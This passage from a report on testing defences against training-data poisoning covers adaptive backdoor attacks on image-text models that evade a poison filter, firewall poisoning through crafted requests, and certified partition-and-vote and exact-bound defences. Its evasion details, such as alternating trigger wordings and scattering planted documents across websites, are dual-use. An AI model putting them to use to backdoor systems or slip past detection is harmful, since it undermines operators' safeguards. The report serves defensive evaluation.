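| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 13% | 33.9% | 16.5% |
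| Text-Guided Backdoor, eight wordings | 29% | 11.5% | 28.8% |

The column without the filter is essential because it shows that hiding the poison in the redesigned BadCLIP++ also ruined the attack, even though the poison escaped detection almost completely. This result supports the idea that effective poison leaves traces. Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample, since alternating between two wordings hid most of the poison without weakening the attack on average. Its results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the fall in detection is too large to dismiss. A more determined attacker might do better still, because the image changes came from a fairly short search of 40 steps with two restarts.

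Other changes to the test affected detection as much as the adaptive attacker did. In the main test against BadCLIP++, the filter found all of the poison, which the results imply was about 0.3% of the data. In a separate experiment with resampled data, the filter found none at any of the four poisoning rates tested between 0 and 5%. Replacing the image and text models that the filter uses to compare examples could cut detection of the same attack from 100% to 1%. A score of 98.4% therefore applies to one combination of attacks, data and settings, and an operator can't assume it will hold for another.

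The results on clean data are the most worrying for operators of multi-source systems. The filter discarded 5–10% of each of three single-source datasets. When Li and colleagues mixed equal amounts of clean data from four sources, it discarded 20% overall, including 41% of one source and 6% of another. Like the filter that compares agencies' archives, it can wrongly flag an unusual source as corrupted.

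### How a defence can block ordinary users

Attackers can tamper with the training data of systems that learn from live traffic by sending them requests. *WAPP* (2026), a paper co-written by staff of the security company Cyshield, studies firewalls that protect websites by learning what ordinary inputs look like. For example, a firewall might learn that usernames contain only letters and digits, and then block a username with a quotation mark, which attackers often use to slip commands into a database. If the training traffic includes malicious requests, the firewall may learn that quotation marks are normal.

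The researchers trained such a firewall on 990 genuine requests to a login page and added malicious ones that existing rules had missed. They then tried ten attack inputs:

- With no poison, the firewall blocked all ten.
- With 0.2% poison, or about two malicious requests, it let through 17% of them on average.
- With 0.5%, or about five requests, it let through half.
- From 1% upwards, it let through all ten.

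Tests on legitimate usernames would not have revealed any of this, because the firewall accepted them all. The researchers call the system "Degraded" at 0.2% and "Broken" at 0.5%, based on thresholds they chose for a score that combines the share of attacks admitted with the share of learned rules that admit at least one attack. The percentages are a poor guide to other systems, because this learner accepted any character it had seen, and one that ignored rare characters would not fail after two requests.

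The paper's own defence works partly that way. It permits a special character only if at least 90% of the observed values contain it, and it also checks, among other things, whether the traffic came from enough different addresses. With this defence, no attack got through even when 10% of the traffic was malicious. But the firewall now blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames on the login page and every legitimate comment in a free-text field on another site, errors that a count of successful attacks would not include.

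Lowering the threshold to 10% stopped the false alarms on a larger set of 43 usernames, and the firewall still blocked all 13 real attacks in that test. But the poisoning experiments used thresholds of 70% or more. At 10%, an attacker needs to supply only a tenth of the values to get a forbidden character accepted.

*WAPP* also tests an attacker who knows some of the checks. The defence requires traffic from at least 50 addresses over at least 12 hours, so the attacker used 60 addresses for more than 12 hours. The attack failed because the target character never reached more than half of the values, well short of the required 90%. The character rule therefore still worked against an attacker who got past the other two checks, but this test did not cover an attacker with enough traffic to beat all three.

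Results depended on the test set even for ordinary inputs. Without the added defence, the firewall blocked none of 15 legitimate comments in one set and 13 of 50 in another. If the true false-alarm rate were 26%, a random set of 15 would produce no false alarms only about 1% of the time, so the two sets probably contained different kinds of comment. A flood service that tested its filters only on dry-season readings could similarly underestimate how often they block legitimate data.

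### Guarantees from separate models and a vote

Each of these tests covers only the attacks somebody tried. A certified guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated budget, even one nobody has thought of, can change a given result.

One way to get such a proof is to split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Levine and Feizi published a method of this kind in 2020. Suppose 100 models vote on whether the river will flood, and the result is 70 to 30. A corrupted part can change only the model trained on it. At worst, that model switches sides, which shrinks the lead of 40 votes by two. After 19 corrupted parts the result is still 51 to 49, but a twentieth could produce a tie. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result survives

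⌊(a − b − 1)/2⌋

corrupted parts, where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof makes no assumption about what the attacker puts in those parts or how much they know.

Splitting the training data among 100 models limits an attack only if an attacker who corrupts one part can't affect the rest. If the operator cut a list of records into 100 equal parts, adding one record at the top would shift records across every boundary and change every part. The operator can avoid this by computing each record's part from the record itself, for instance with a hash. The models must also have nothing else in common that an attacker could corrupt. If all 100 started from the same poisoned language model, they could all fail together.

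When records are assigned to parts at random, the guarantee covers a number of corrupted records. A dishonest agency with 1,000 records would have some in nearly every part, so the guarantee would not cover it. Putting each source wholly into one part solves this. The agency can then change only one vote, however many records it falsifies, and a result of 70 to 30 holds with up to 19 corrupted sources. With ten agencies and one model for each, a vote of 8 to 2 holds with up to two dishonest agencies, and a unanimous vote holds with up to four.

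The guarantee again depends on knowing which data belong to one source. If a web-trained system assigned each website to one of 100 parts, an attacker who put 250 documents on a single site would affect one vote. If the attacker posted the same documents as comments on 250 different sites, they would reach about 92 of the 100 parts, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The attack might still fail, since each part would contain only two or three of the documents, and experiments on planted documents suggest that corrupting a model takes far more. But those experiments cover only known attacks and don't prove that the system is safe.

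Sosnin and colleagues point out that training and running many models is expensive. Training need not take much more computation than usual if each of the 100 models is trained on only a hundredth of the data. The larger drawbacks are that every forecast requires running all 100 models and that each model has less data to learn from. A model trained on one agency's archive may have had no examples of rain on melting snow. The guarantee also covers only whether an attacker can easily change the forecast, not whether the forecast is correct. If 70 models make the same mistake without any attack, their wrong forecast can still be certified as stable.

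### Exact answers for small models

Other methods certify an ordinary training run without splitting the data. Abstract Gradient Training, by Sosnin and colleagues, follows training step by step and computes a range for every parameter wide enough to cover all permitted attacks. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer, no permitted attack can change it. Such methods are sound, meaning they never certify an answer that a permitted attack could change. But they are incomplete, meaning they may fail to certify a safe answer, because the ranges also cover many models that no permitted attack could produce.

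In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed this slack with mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each training example has an unknown that is 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 if not. They combined the attacker's options, every training step and the final test into a single problem. A solver searches for more damaging attacks while proving lower and lower limits on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the worst attack found equals the limit, no attack can be worse. If time runs out first, the limit is still valid, but the true worst case may be milder.

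This approach is limited to small problems. The experiments used linear models and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 examples, the solver could find the exact answer within an hour only when the attacker flipped at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five examples out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The solver doesn't have to check them one by one, but the problem gets harder quickly as the number of flipped labels grows.

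On these small problems, the exact method still improved on existing incomplete methods, which could guarantee only 0% accuracy in every setting tried. Researchers can also use the worst-case attacks from the exact solutions to check whether their own attacks are strong enough. In one example, altering the answers in 50 of 320 diabetes records kept a model from converging during training.

The proof covers a single training run with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of examples, so the service needs a new proof if it retrains its model from a different random start. Partition-and-vote works with models of any size and is more practical for real systems, but its guarantee is often looser because it assumes that a corrupted part of the training data can always change its model's vote.

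### What tests leave open

No experiment or proof can establish that the adversary model matches real attackers. The TrojAI backdoors came from NIST, the image-text attacks from research papers, and the firewall attacks from a simulator. An operator can hire outside testers and let them choose how to attack, which may reveal an entry point missing from the specification. Testers of the flood service, for example, might ignore the gauges and phone the duty officer. But hired testers have different skills, budgets and motives from a criminal or a hostile state, so their failure is reassuring only about attackers like them.

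It is also unclear how often attacks on several entry points do more harm together than separately. Most studies test one entry point at a time, and the camera-radar study explicitly excluded simultaneous attacks. There is some evidence that the combination can matter, since Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning two stages of fine-tuning worked while poisoning either stage alone achieved little. Defences can also work less well against combined attacks. Li and colleagues' filter caught all the poison from one attack when it was alone in the dataset. When they included a second attack, the filter caught all of the second attack's poison but only 5% of the first's.

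In the flood service, a tamperer might lower the gauge readings by 15 cm, too little to suppress a warning, while a planted news story reports that the river is falling. Either might fail alone, but together they could persuade the duty officer to wait. With five budget levels at each of four entry points, counting no attack as one level, there are 625 combinations to test, compared with 17 if only one point is attacked at a time, so the service could begin with pairs that feed the same decision, such as gauges and news reports.

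Finally, a test measures the system only as it is that day. A search tool finds different pages every day, and retraining changes the forecasting model every month. After each change, the flood service could run a fixed set of attacks on a private copy of the system, together with ordinary inputs to measure false alarms. This would catch a defence that had stopped working, for instance because a new agency's records had shifted a filter's threshold. It wouldn't show whether the defence stops new attacks, and developers may gradually tune the defence to the fixed set, as the TrojAI teams did with their training models. Each round of testing therefore also needs new attacks that the developers haven't seen.

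If 100 randomly chosen attacks all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such attacks would succeed. This estimate is less useful against an adversary, who will look for attacks that work instead of choosing them at random.
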